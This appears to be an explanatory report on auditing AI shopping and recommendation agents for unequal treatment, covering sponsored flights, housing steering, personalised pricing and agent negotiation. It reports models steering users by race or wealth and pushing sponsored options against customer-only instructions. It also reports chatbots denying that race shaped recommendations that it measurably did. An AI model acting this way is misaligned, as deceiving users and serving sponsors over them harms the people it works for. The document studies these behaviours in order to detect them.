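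Telling the model how much money the user has comes closer to isolating the effect of wealth, but stated wealth doesn't fully explain the recommendations. In one test where users couldn't afford either flight, Gemini 3 Pro still recommended the sponsored one to 84% of high-status users and GPT-5.1 to 31%. The researchers don't list either model among those that did this to low-status users, so something about the job or the trip affected the recommendations.

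Nor does the study show that sponsorship made the models treat the two groups more unequally, because every trial included a sponsor. To measure that, an auditor would run the same requests without the sponsorship instruction and calculate

interaction = (high-status rate with sponsor − high-status rate without) − (low-status rate with sponsor − low-status rate without)

Suppose that, without a sponsor, the models would have recommended the expensive flight to 20% of high-status users and 5% of low-status users. Sponsorship would then have raised those rates by 44.1 and 43.6 points, so the interaction between sponsorship and status would account for only half a point of the 15.5-point difference between the groups. If the models would never have recommended the expensive flight without a sponsor, the interaction would account for the whole difference.

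## Do recommendations differ by gender, race or country?

Language models often recommend different products, neighbourhoods or university courses when a prompt states someone's race or gender. When only a name suggests the person's race or gender and the model chooses from fixed options, the differences are usually too small to distinguish from chance. There is less evidence on differences by country. Most of these studies record which items a model suggests but not their prices, so it is harder to tell who is worse off than when there is a price gap between rich and poor users.

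### Ten products for a named group

Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to imagine recommending products for a particular group, such as Black women. The model had to list ten types of product, without brand names, and write two sentences about each, including why people in that group would need it. The researchers combined five races (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (women, men and non-binary people). They collected 15 replies for each of the 15 groups, 225 lists in all, and compared the words in three ways.

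**Marked words** are words that turn up much more often for one group than for a reference group, such as White people or men. The method compares the odds of the word in the two sets of lists:

l = ln[(a + α) ÷ (A − a + 1 − α)] − ln[(b + α) ÷ (B − b + 1 − α)]

z = l ÷ √[1/(a + α) + 1/(A − a + 1 − α) + 1/(b + α) + 1/(B − b + 1 − α)]

Here a is how often the word appears in the group's lists, and A is the total number of words in them. The reference group's counts are b and B. The word's share of all words in both sets is α, which keeps the formula usable when one group never gets the word. A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96.

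In an invented example from the paper, "rice" makes up 14 of the 28 words listed for Asian women and none of the 12 listed for White men. So α is 14/40 = 0.35, l is about 3.57 and z is about 2.03, which is just enough. (The published working contains arithmetic slips and arrives at 2.28.)

In the real lists, the distinctive words included "body", "oil", "hair" and "beard" for Black people, "cream", "tea" and "rice" for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" for White people. There were none for Latino people. The paper's results for gender are inconsistent. In its table, men have distinctive words such as "shaver", "smartwatch" and "speaker", and women have none. In its text, men have none, and the list for women is identical to the table's list for White people. The table is probably right.

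These lists of words are weaker evidence than they appear. "Air" and "purifier" have exactly the same score because they come from one product, and "reusable", "water" and "bottle" probably come from one product too. Xu and colleagues also don't report any correction for testing many words. Some findings barely pass the threshold, including "rice" and "masks" at 2.003, while others, such as "body" for Black people at 3.8, are much more secure.

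The researchers removed pronouns and words for race and gender from the text, then trained a classifier to predict the group from the remaining words. The classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. It distinguished other racial groups from White people with 98% accuracy, compared with about 50% for random guessing. For gender, the accuracy was 70% and varied a great deal between comparisons.

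High accuracy shows that the lists differ reliably, but not that they differ much. If two groups got the same nine products, and the tenth was always hair oil for one group and headphones for the other, a classifier would be right every time even though the lists were 90% identical. The classifier in this test also used the explanations, in which GPT-4o had to explain why a product suited the group. Words like "cultural" could reveal the group even if the products were the same.

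**Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) ÷ M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) ÷ M(w)]

P(w) and Q(w) are the word's share of each group's lists, and M(w) is their average. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the groups have no words in common. If one group's lists are 75% "skincare" and 25% "electronics", and the other's are the reverse, the divergence is about 0.19.

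Xu and colleagues used a divergence measure to rank the words that contributed most to each difference between groups. "Rug", "fragrance" and "attire" were more typical of women's lists, and "mat", "sneakers" and "professional" of men's. But this method ranks some words highest even when the differences are noise. For Latino people, it produced "hair", "gel" and "cultural", although the marked-words test had found nothing. An auditor could supply the missing baseline for noise by measuring the divergence between two random halves of the same group's replies, then comparing each divergence between groups with it.

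### When the group is the whole request

The requests in this experiment differed between groups. The only information each prompt gave about the person was race and gender, and it asked why the products suited that group. A model that recommended the same ten products to everybody would arguably have ignored the question. Kantharuban and colleagues cite a 2023 study of restaurant recommendations by Shen and colleagues, among others, for the view that different results for the same request are a sign of stereotyping, but that argument doesn't easily apply here.

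The experiment measures what GPT-4o associates with a group. It doesn't show that a Black woman who asks the same model for headphones would be offered hair oil, because the experiment doesn't involve shoppers. The group describes the recipient, as it would if someone were choosing a present for a stranger.

It is more useful to test whether recommendations still differ between groups once the model knows what the person wants. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025), the differences mostly faded. When users of a film recommender said that they liked action films, the lists for different groups became more alike.

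*Where Should I Study?* tested Llama and Gemma models on recommending degree programmes and found gender differences even when users stated their interests. Both models matched men's interests better than women's, and Gemma did worst for transgender users. A transgender user who asked about computer science was more likely to get suggestions such as social work. Women and transgender users still received many social-policy courses when the prompt stressed a strong background in engineering. These differences are much harder to defend as personalisation than differences in product recommendations for someone the model knows little about, because these users had said what they wanted.

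Users in different groups may get the same recommendations but be given different reasons for them. Kantharuban and colleagues compared the explanations in university recommendations for students who had the same concern about cost and whose requests differed only in dialect. The explanations put more emphasis on part-time work for Black students, on lenient admissions for Hispanic students and on in-state tuition for Asian students.

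### Neighbourhoods and apartments

Housing has attracted some of the largest audits, partly because US estate agents have a long history of steering Black and White buyers to different areas. In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in ten large US cities. According to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 consistently steered Black and White users towards neighbourhoods where their own race was the majority. It often sent people with housing vouchers, a government rent subsidy, to areas with fewer opportunities.

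These studies measure a neighbourhood's "opportunity" with an index that adds up seven standardised census measures, as described in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which reuses the method. Income, rent and home ownership raise the score, while poverty, unemployment, public assistance and single motherhood lower it. High rent is a reasonable sign of a desirable area, but counting it as an advantage means that an agent that finds someone a cheaper neighbourhood will seem to have harmed them.

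Samad and colleagues extended the work to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.1, and four cities. Users said they were Black, Hispanic or White, or didn't mention race, and the model returned five zip codes. The researchers ran each version of the request 20 times, producing 20,160 sets of recommendations. They calculated the correlation between how often a model recommended a zip code and the share of its residents who were of the user's race.

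When the prompt gave only the user's race, usually only one of the seven models steered Black users towards Black areas in Chicago, Houston or New York, and one significant result among seven could easily be chance. More models steered them this way in Los Angeles.

Adding a lifestyle preference typically increased the number of models that steered, the opposite of what happened with action films. The kind of preference may explain the increase. When users gave a budget and a maximum distance, there was generally no steering except in Houston. Requests for subjective qualities such as safety or community leave a model more room to guess. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families to majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of which scored low on the opportunity index. When White, Hispanic and unidentified users made the same family request, the models sent them mainly to the North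 Side.

The direction of steering also varied by city. In Houston, some models steered Black users away from Black areas once the prompt included a preference, and models often steered Hispanic users away from Hispanic areas. An auditor who tested only Houston would have reported the opposite pattern from one who tested only Los Angeles, and both would have presented their result as a general fact about the model.

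### A fixed list of apartments

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested newer models on real listings and found almost no differences between groups. Lo invented 150 renters in New York, each with a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the model received 120 listings, 40 of which met all the conditions, and recommended five. The request included no name, a White-sounding name, a Black-sounding name, or a sentence saying that the renter had a voucher. Lo made 6,840 calls to two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5.

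The main measure was how much more the recommended apartments cost than the best matches in the same list. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 model, a White-sounding name raised this excess by $5.32 a month compared with no name, and a Black-sounding name raised it by $7.82, a difference of $2.50 between the two. Neither name's effect was distinguishable from zero. Across the three models, one of 48 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. None of another 105 comparisons, on the characteristics of the surrounding neighbourhoods, showed a significant difference.

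The one exception favoured the user: Claude's excess fell by $27.60 a month when renters mentioned a voucher. Lo treats this as a result to retest, because Claude's answers varied more between repeats of the same request than between versions of it.

The cheaper GPT-5.6 model gave unreadable replies to 4.7% of requests without a name and 2.4% of requests with a Black-sounding name. Lo calculated that, in the worst case, the unreadable replies could put the true effect of a Black-sounding name anywhere from −$120 to +$140 a month. That case is unlikely, but it means the data don't strictly rule out a difference of $50 a month, which a renter would notice.

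Recommendations could still be poor when groups were treated equally. When renters said that rent mattered most, the recommended apartments cost an average of $606 a month more than the five cheapest that met their conditions.

The stated-race tests found steering, but this one didn't. Lo points to the fixed list, which keeps the model from picking a neighbourhood from memory. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in how they signal race, which models they test and how much detail they give about each option. An auditor could separate the effects of the list and the signal by asking the same model for apartments with and without a list, using a name in some requests and a stated race in others under each condition.

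### Advice about pay, benefits and purchases

The best-known test of how names affect advice is *What's in a Name?* (2024), by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko. It used 42 prompt templates, including some about purchases. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the advice disadvantaged names associated with racial minorities and women, and Black women's names fared worst. Later name tests have mostly not shown such a consistent order. The hiring results from AgentFairBench were in the opposite direction, with White men's names scoring lowest.

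*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules don't depend on gender. On legal questions, only Qwen3's answers differed by ethnicity, with Black users more likely than White users to get an answer that helped their case.

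Wrongly telling users that they don't qualify for something is a clearer harm than showing them a different list of products, because eligibility questions have a right answer and the users may never apply. Auditors could run similar tests for bank accounts or loans with published eligibility rules, and check each answer without knowing the user's tastes.

### Countries and languages

Differences between countries are harder to interpret, because a good recommendation often should change with local plugs, prices and delivery. In the 2023 test of film lists, country produced one of the widest spreads of any attribute, but nobody checked whether the films were available or popular in each country.

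Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2024), cited in *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), found that US-centred models favoured global brands over local ones for goods such as shoes and clothing. This is mainly a finding about brands, but it becomes unequal treatment of users if the agent leaves out equally good, cheaper local products that people in some countries could buy.

Chu and Hou's own experiment suggests that language may matter. They gave three models ten skincare products, one from a famous brand and nine from invented ones. When all the specifications were identical, the models chose the famous brand in all 670 trials, in both English and Chinese. When the researchers gave an invented brand a slightly better rating, Claude Sonnet chose that brand in 11% of the English trials but 22% of the English and Chinese trials combined, so its rate in Chinese must have been higher. For Gemini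 3 Flash, the figures were 88% and 83%, which implies a lower rate in Chinese. Two shoppers considering the same products could therefore get different advice because they used different languages.

Word-based measures don't help when comparing recommendations across languages, because lists in English and Chinese share almost no words. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) instead has a model act as a travel planner and give scores along with its advice, so an auditor can compare the scores directly across languages.

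### The atlas of everyday decisions

The 506 cases that Alexander and colleagues collected come closest to the small choices that a personal agent makes all day. But the researchers assigned the demographic group to the agent itself. They told GPT-5.4 to be a certain person, such as a Native American man, and then gave it a situation and two options. The model was not choosing for a separate user of another race or gender.

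In one case, the persona needed paid childcare and could either reserve a place at a large centre online or text a small home-based provider with the same hours and price. Nine of the 20 White personas chose the centre, compared with only 1 in 20 of the Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Native American personas. Across 20 cases with a similar choice between a formal and an informal option, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. If an agent made the same assumption about its user, that person could have fewer written records to support a refund or a complaint.

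Leisure cases show that such patterns are inconsistent. At a fishing tournament, 17 of 20 Native American personas chose the formal option, going first to the organised visitors' tent, compared with 4 of 20 Hispanic personas. During a break in a volleyball match, all 20 non-binary personas and 11 of the 20 men walked to a quieter, more distant restroom. In almost half of the 506 cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, which would be rare among 20 real people.

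The personas may have produced some of these differences. The model that wrote them was told to describe how each person approaches the choice being tested, so it could have written the stereotype into the description, which the agent then followed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in a broadly similar order in 93% and 94% of the 306 cases they repeated, but they used the same descriptions, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

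The researchers also asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved a review. People who saw the same pair of cases agreed only 52.9% of the time. They paid more attention to larger gaps between groups when the groups differed in political views, but not when they differed in race or gender. Some participants dismissed a difference because it seemed realistic. In one such case, female personas set off an alarm when a stranger approached, while male personas spoke through the doorbell. Public opinion may therefore be a poor way for auditors to choose cases, since people are least likely to report the stereotypes that most of them share.

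### Does stating an identity matter more than a name?

In tests that compare signals of a user's race directly, the choice of signal, such as a name or a stated identity, affects the results. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each signal shifted a model's answers from those it gave without one, then compared the shifts for Black and White users. The two groups' shifts were almost identical with names (a correlation of about 0.99) but differed more with stated identities (about 0.89). For the same group, the shifts from two different kinds of signal had a correlation of only about 0.66. Adding any name changed the answers more than the race it suggested did.

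Those questions were about health, pay and law, but the figures from Kantharuban and colleagues show a similar ranking for neighbourhood recommendations, using indirect hints about the user's race instead of names. After each list, they asked the chatbot whether race had influenced it. Chatbots usually said yes to non-White users who had stated their race, but did so in at most 7.7% of cases when the user had only hinted at it. The table shows the average share of residents who were of the user's own race in the neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended.

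| User's race | No sign of race | Sign of race, influence denied | Sign of race, influence admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

The right-hand column mostly covers stated identities, and its figure for Black users is about three times the figure with no sign of race. The middle column mostly covers hints of identity. The rise there is much smaller, but users had no way of learning about it because the chatbot denied it.

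A stated identity can therefore have a large effect on a model's recommendations even if a name has only a small one. The effect of stated identity matters most for agents that store facts about their users, because a profile or memory can add "the user is a Black woman" to every request, long after she mentioned it for some other purpose. The small effect of names is reassuring for requests that reveal little else about the user. But people also differ in how they write, and Rufus gave more wrong answers in some dialects even when the prompt contained no name or stated identity.

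## Do different users pay different prices for the same item?

The gaps between wealthy and poor users came from the agent's choice among options with fixed prices. To detect personalised pricing, where the seller varies the price by user, an auditor has to compare what different users would pay for the same item.

### A synchronised price check

The auditor works through these steps:

1. Choose an exact item, including its size, seller, store and delivery option.
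2. Set up accounts that differ in one respect, such as the type of phone.
3. Add control accounts, each identical to one of the test accounts.
4. Open the item on every account at the same moment and from the same place.
5. Repeat this for many items on several days.

The identical accounts measure the noise floor:

effect of the difference = share of items priced differently for accounts that differ − share priced differently for identical accounts

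Suppose an iPhone account and an Android account see different prices for 6% of items, while two identical iPhone accounts see different prices for 4%. The type of phone then accounts for two of those six percentage points. This is a rate across all items, so the auditor still can't tell whether the phone caused the price difference for any particular item.

### From location checks to control accounts

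Mikians and co-authors began this line of work in 2012, when they found that prices for e-books and office equipment at some popular online shops varied with the shopper's location or the page that sent them there. To cover more shops, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues gave 340 volunteers a browser extension in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013). When a volunteer highlighted a price, the extension opened the same page from 14 places around the world at almost the same time. The researchers then checked 21 suspicious retailers daily for a week, collecting 188,000 prices.

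At most of these retailers, prices for the same product differed by 10% to 30% between places, and a few cheap products cost three times as much in one place as in another. The researchers discarded any gap that exchange rates could explain and checked by hand for taxes and shipping. Finland was the most expensive location. Some retailers also varied prices within the United States, and one home-improvement shop consistently charged more in New York than in Chicago.

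The researchers also trained two browser personas, one affluent and one budget-conscious, and found no differences between the prices shown to each from the same place at the same time. The study is therefore evidence of pricing by location, not by apparent wealth.

Location can still be a proxy for a group. The blog post *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (mathbabe, 2013) quotes a newspaper's test of more than 1,000 products on the office-supply site Staples.com. About a third varied in price, by 8% on average, and prices tended to be higher in rural areas, which are also poorer. The blogger guessed that prices would differ by race too, because US neighbourhoods are segregated. An auditor could test this by matching the price in each zip code to census data.

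Hannak, Soeller and colleagues added the control accounts in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They recruited 300 people to search ten general retailers and six travel sites from their own browsers. Each search triggered two identical searches from clean browsers with no history. Differences between the two clean browsers' results measured noise, and any further differences between the real user's results and a clean browser's indicated personalisation.

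On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. Home Depot, Sears and several travel sites had a higher share, and the real users' prices were higher on average. For example, one user saw a hotel room for $633 that was $565 in both clean browsers. The researchers couldn't tell which characteristics of these users raised the price.

They then built test accounts that differed in one feature at a time. Three of the results concerned prices:

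- Cheaptickets and Orbitz charged logged-in members about $12 less on roughly 5% of hotels.
- Travelocity charged people browsing on an iPhone or iPad about $15 less on roughly 5% of hotels.
- Home Depot showed Android users different prices on about 6% of products, but the average difference was only 41 cents.

These are cases of personalisation, but the study didn't compare demographic groups. If iPhone owners are richer on average, Travelocity's discount would have favoured richer people without using any income data.

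### Why one control account may not be enough

Expedia's results show why control accounts are needed. The hotels shown to a Windows 7 account and a Mac account overlapped by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those shown to two identical Windows 7 accounts overlapped by only 0.4, so the operating system couldn't explain the differences. Hannak and colleagues concluded that Expedia was running an experiment that randomly assigned each visitor to one of at least three versions of the site, using a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. Some versions put more expensive hotels near the top, but the price of each hotel stayed the same.

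When the researchers deleted the cookie after every search, 62% of the results matched the first version, 21% the second and 9% the third. At those rates, two identical accounts would land in the same version about 44% of the time, and the auditor would then see no noise. Five identical accounts would do so only about 9% of the time, so an auditor should use several control accounts.

### What the pricing companies told the regulator

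Outside tests show prices but not the data used to set them. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice to other firms to hand over documents about *surveillance pricing*. This is the FTC's term for using personal data to set prices. The FTC's *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) reports its staff's first findings, based on documents from six of the eight companies.

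The six companies together had at least 250 clients, including grocery, clothing and hardware shops. Some of their tools set prices for a whole group of stores. Others can tailor offers to an individual, using data such as location, past purchases, mouse movements and items left in a cart. For example, a pharmacy could withhold a discount from regular customers because it expects them to buy anyway. Several companies said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%.

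The FTC's staff paper provides weaker evidence of individual pricing than the agency's press release suggests. According to the press release, details such as location and browser history "can be frequently used" to set individual prices. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, points out that the paper's use cases are all hypothetical, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. Two commissioners objected to the early release, which *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) calls a rushed attempt to get a press release out before the change of president. The documents show what sellers can do, but staff didn't measure what any consumer paid, so the paper can't show how common the practice is or which groups lose from it.

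### The Instacart test

The grocery-delivery company Instacart bought Eversight in 2022 and used its software to run price experiments for retailers. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union tested the prices shoppers saw. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five sessions covering three Safeway and two Target stores. In each session, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their Instacart carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 submitted complete and correct records.

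Different shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average, and up to 23% above it. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The total for an identical basket varied by about 7% on average. In Seattle, the same basket cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93.

Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same set of prices. At a Target in Saint Paul, about a quarter of shoppers were in the cheapest group, at $81.24, and 5% were in the most expensive, at $86.78. One session held in a single conference room had similar results, so location doesn't explain the pattern.

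The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income, even when they compared people looking at the same item. With 193 people, the test could have missed a small gap. If basket totals within a store have a standard deviation of about $3, comparing two equal halves of the sample would reliably detect only a gap of about $1.20 or more. For a group that made up a tenth of the sample, the gap would have to be about $2 or more. The volunteers were unusually comfortable with technology, and all but a few joined through a video call.

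Instacart told the researchers that it assigned prices at random and used no personal or demographic data, which fits the results. It added that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide who gets discounts. The test had no identical control accounts, such as several new accounts with no history. Including them would have shown whether prices differed between identical accounts, without relying on Instacart's word.

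Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year. That is about 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries, so the family would lose that much only if it always paid the high price instead of the low one. If Instacart reassigned shoppers between tests, much of the difference would average out.

Instacart had offered the price tests to retailers since 2023 and ended them on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits the investigation for the decision.

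Experiments that set prices at random give every group the same chance of a high price. But sellers run them to learn how much customers will pay, and could use the results to raise prices in places where people have few other shops. A later audit might then find price differences between neighbourhoods that didn't exist during the experiment.

The studies therefore support different conclusions:

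| Study | Random price experiments | Prices based on the user's data or location | Prices that differ by demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikians and colleagues | Not fully ruled out | Yes for location, no for affluent browsing | Not tested |
| Hannak and colleagues | Found for hotel rankings, not prices | Yes, for membership and type of device | Not tested |
| FTC | Not measured | Tools exist, use not measured | Not measured |
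| Groundwork Collaborative | Yes, by the company's account | None found | None found |

### Prices that reach the user through an agent

Personalised prices still worry consumer advocates. In CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* (2026), Groundwork Collaborative's head, Lindsay Owens, warned that AI could put an end to the fixed price. Her warning is a forecast, and an auditor who wants to test it on a shopping agent faces an extra difficulty, since both the agent and the shop can respond to the user. Their effects add up:

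price gap = gap from choosing different items + gap from different prices for the same item

To separate the effect of the agent's selection from that of the shop's pricing, the auditor can look up every recommended item in a clean browser at the moment of the recommendation. Suppose the agent's purchases cost wealthy users $230 on average and poor users $200. If the same items cost $222 and $200 in the clean browser, the agent's selection accounts for $22 of the gap and the shop's pricing for $8. The auditor should also compare the price the agent quotes with the price at checkout, because an agent may repeat an old price from a web page.

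The information a shop can use to set a price also depends on how the agent connects to it. If the agent browses from its own company's servers, the shop may not see the user's location or cookies. If the agent logs in to the user's account, the shop can use the whole purchase history.

### When agents bargain

Prices can also differ because an agent negotiates them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled for them over real belongings, such as a snowboard and a folding bike. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

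For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are sizeable, since the average price was $20.05. The same buyer and seller traded the folding bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A separate study described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* found that weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between evenly matched agents.

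Users' bargaining instructions mattered much less in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, found nearly the reverse. Participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota, once as buyer and once as seller. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. Everyone earned a bonus for getting a better price, so differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

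The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, yet the writers' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. That figure covers all the measured characteristics together, so gender alone may account for much less. The text of the instructions explained 63%. Some of the patterns were the opposite of those in negotiations between humans. According to Imas's slides, better models made little difference.

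The two experiments' results may differ because of their designs. In Project Deal, Claude wrote each agent's instructions from a short interview, which probably reduced the effect of differences in how well people explain what they want. In the car experiment, people wrote the whole strategy themselves. A stronger model also helps most against a weaker one, and the advantage may cancel out if both sides have a strong model.

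### A gap without a group signal

An agent that follows everyone's instructions equally well can still get worse prices for one group. Suppose car buyers pay $19,600 on average if they tell their agent what opening offer to make, and $20,200 if they don't. If 70% of one group and 40% of another specify an opening offer, the first group will pay $19,780 on average and the second $19,960, a gap of $180. This gap can arise even if the agent doesn't know users' names, dialects or profiles. MIT Sloan reports that warmth helped agents reach deals in a 2025 contest between negotiating agents, so tone could have a similar effect.

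This is disparate impact, so a matched pair with identical instructions would miss it. An auditor needs three separate tests:

| Keep the same | Change | A price difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and model | The user's name or another group signal | Someone in the negotiation responds to the signal |
| Model, with no group signal | Instructions, using those that real members of each group wrote | The agent gets worse results from one group's instructions |
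| Instructions | Model | What a weaker model costs the user |

For the second test, the auditor should give all participants the same item and the same limits, and remove names from their instructions. The auditor should then run each participant's instructions with the same set of sellers, several times per seller, so that nobody gets a worse price through an unlucky match. Repeating one person's instructions measures the noise floor, which is how much prices vary by chance.

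If the writers' average prices have a standard deviation of $600, an auditor needs about 175 writers in each group to reliably detect the $180 gap, no matter how many negotiations they run.

The third test also requires knowing what share of each group uses the weaker model. If 60% of poor users and 30% of wealthy users had the weaker agent, and buyers using it paid $2.45 more per item, as in Project Deal, poor users would pay about 74 cents more per item on average. The auditor can't rely on complaints to reveal this gap. Project Deal participants rated their deals about equally fair with either model, averaging 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with the weaker Haiku on a scale where 4 was even-handed.

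## Which changes to an agent shrink the gap?

An auditor can also test a remedy. The auditor changes one part of the agent, such as the data it can read or a sentence in its instructions, sends the same requests again, and calculates

effect of the remedy = gap with the change − gap without it

Both gaps are uncertain, so the effect is more uncertain than either. If each gap has a standard error of $7.50 and the two audits use different requests, the effect has a standard error of about $10.60. A fall in the gap from $40 to $25 could then be due to chance. Sending both versions the same requests usually reduces the uncertainty, because differences between requests cancel out.

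The auditor should also check that the agent is still useful, because one that recommends the same flight to everyone has no gap either.

### Withholding data

Priyanshu and colleagues blocked one field of the user's profile at a time. The table shows the gap between wealthy and poor users for four of their models.

| | Flights: full profile | Finances blocked | Employment blocked | Insurance, per month: full profile | Finances blocked | Employment blocked |
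|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |

Blocking finances nearly removed the gap, but blocking employment made it larger. For flights, the gap grew in 12 of the 13 models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40%, from $122 to $171. (One passage in the paper gives $151 for blocking either employment or neighbourhood. The full results list $171 and $131, which average $151.)

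Removing data can widen a gap because the removed field may have been diluting a stronger signal. Suppose an agent estimates wealth by the share of profile fields that suggest money. Among both wealthy and poor personas, half have senior jobs and half have hourly ones. With five fields, wealthy personas score 60% on average and poor ones 40%. Without the employment field, they score 62.5% and 37.5%, so the difference grows by a quarter even though the agent has less information. Removing employment would also remove any gap between executives and hourly workers, so the agent may not treat users less equally overall.

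Blocking finances succeeds partly because the design pairs each wealthy persona with a poor one who is otherwise the same. Once the agent can't see their finances, the two look identical, and any remaining gap is noise.

Real users' profiles contain proxies for wealth, such as job seniority. Suppose an agent recommends flights that cost $100 more to people with senior jobs, and 80% of wealthy users but only 20% of poor users have such jobs. Even if the agent couldn't see users' finances, it would recommend flights that cost wealthy users an average of (0.8 − 0.2) × $100 = $60 more. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that blocking single attributes isn't enough, because agents can work out wealth from whatever remains. That is plausible for real profiles, but their blocking test doesn't demonstrate it. An auditor could test it by giving wealthy and poor personas jobs and neighbourhoods in realistic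 proportions.

The company that runs the agent can block a data field, and users can decline to connect their inbox. Users probably lose little from this when the agent is searching for flights. But an insurance agent that knows nothing about a user's savings can't warn them that they would struggle to pay a high deductible. A company could give the agent financial data for some tasks and withhold it for others, which would also fit contextual integrity. The study measured prices, not how well the recommendations suited users, so it doesn't show how much less useful the agent becomes when data is blocked.

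### A price limit

In the same experiment, the gap shrank more when users set a price limit than when they asked for the cheapest flight. Asking for the cheapest flight left gaps of between $20 and $208 in three models. A limit of $200 brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception.

Part of the improvement comes simply from the narrower range of prices. The cheapest flight cost $91, so the average prices of two lists that stay within a $200 limit can differ by at most $109, even if the agent still favours expensive flights for wealthy users. The researchers set the limit so that only about a quarter of the catalogue qualified. A $600 limit would allow a much larger gap, and the agent might treat it as a budget to spend.

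A dollar limit is also easy to enforce, because the company can apply it in the search tool so that the model never receives a flight that costs more. "Cheapest" could work the same way if the tool sorted by price, but the user's other conditions, such as avoiding a 4 a.m. departure, would have to become filters too.

A strict limit hides good options just above it, and in insurance it can even raise the user's total bill. The experiment's limit for insurance was $220 a month. A $200 plan that leaves someone with $3,000 in medical bills costs $5,400 a year, while a $300 plan that leaves them with $500 costs $4,100. The limit would exclude the $300 plan, even though it is cheaper overall. For insurance, a limit on the expected total yearly cost would be safer than one on the monthly premium.

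### Instructions from the company

The company that runs a shopping site writes the agent's system prompt, so it can tell the agent whose interests to serve. Wu and colleagues tested this in their flight-booking experiment, where the prompt already asked the model to favour sponsoring airlines. They added one of three instructions:

- **Customer:** act only in the customer's best interests.
- **Equality:** give equal consideration to the customer and the website.
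- **Company:** act only in the website's best interests.

As intended, many models recommended the expensive sponsored flight least often when told to serve only the customer and most often under the company instruction. But even under the customer-only instruction, many still recommended it to some customers.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini got worse, recommending the sponsored flight more often in all but one case, and frequently more than 90% of the time, even under the customer instruction. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often under all three instructions, including the one to serve only the website. Rewording alone probably didn't cause these shifts, since rephrasing the original sponsorship request made no significant difference across the models.

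Maier and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o. The customer instruction cut the model's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. The rate was 35% with the equality instruction and 47% with the company instruction.

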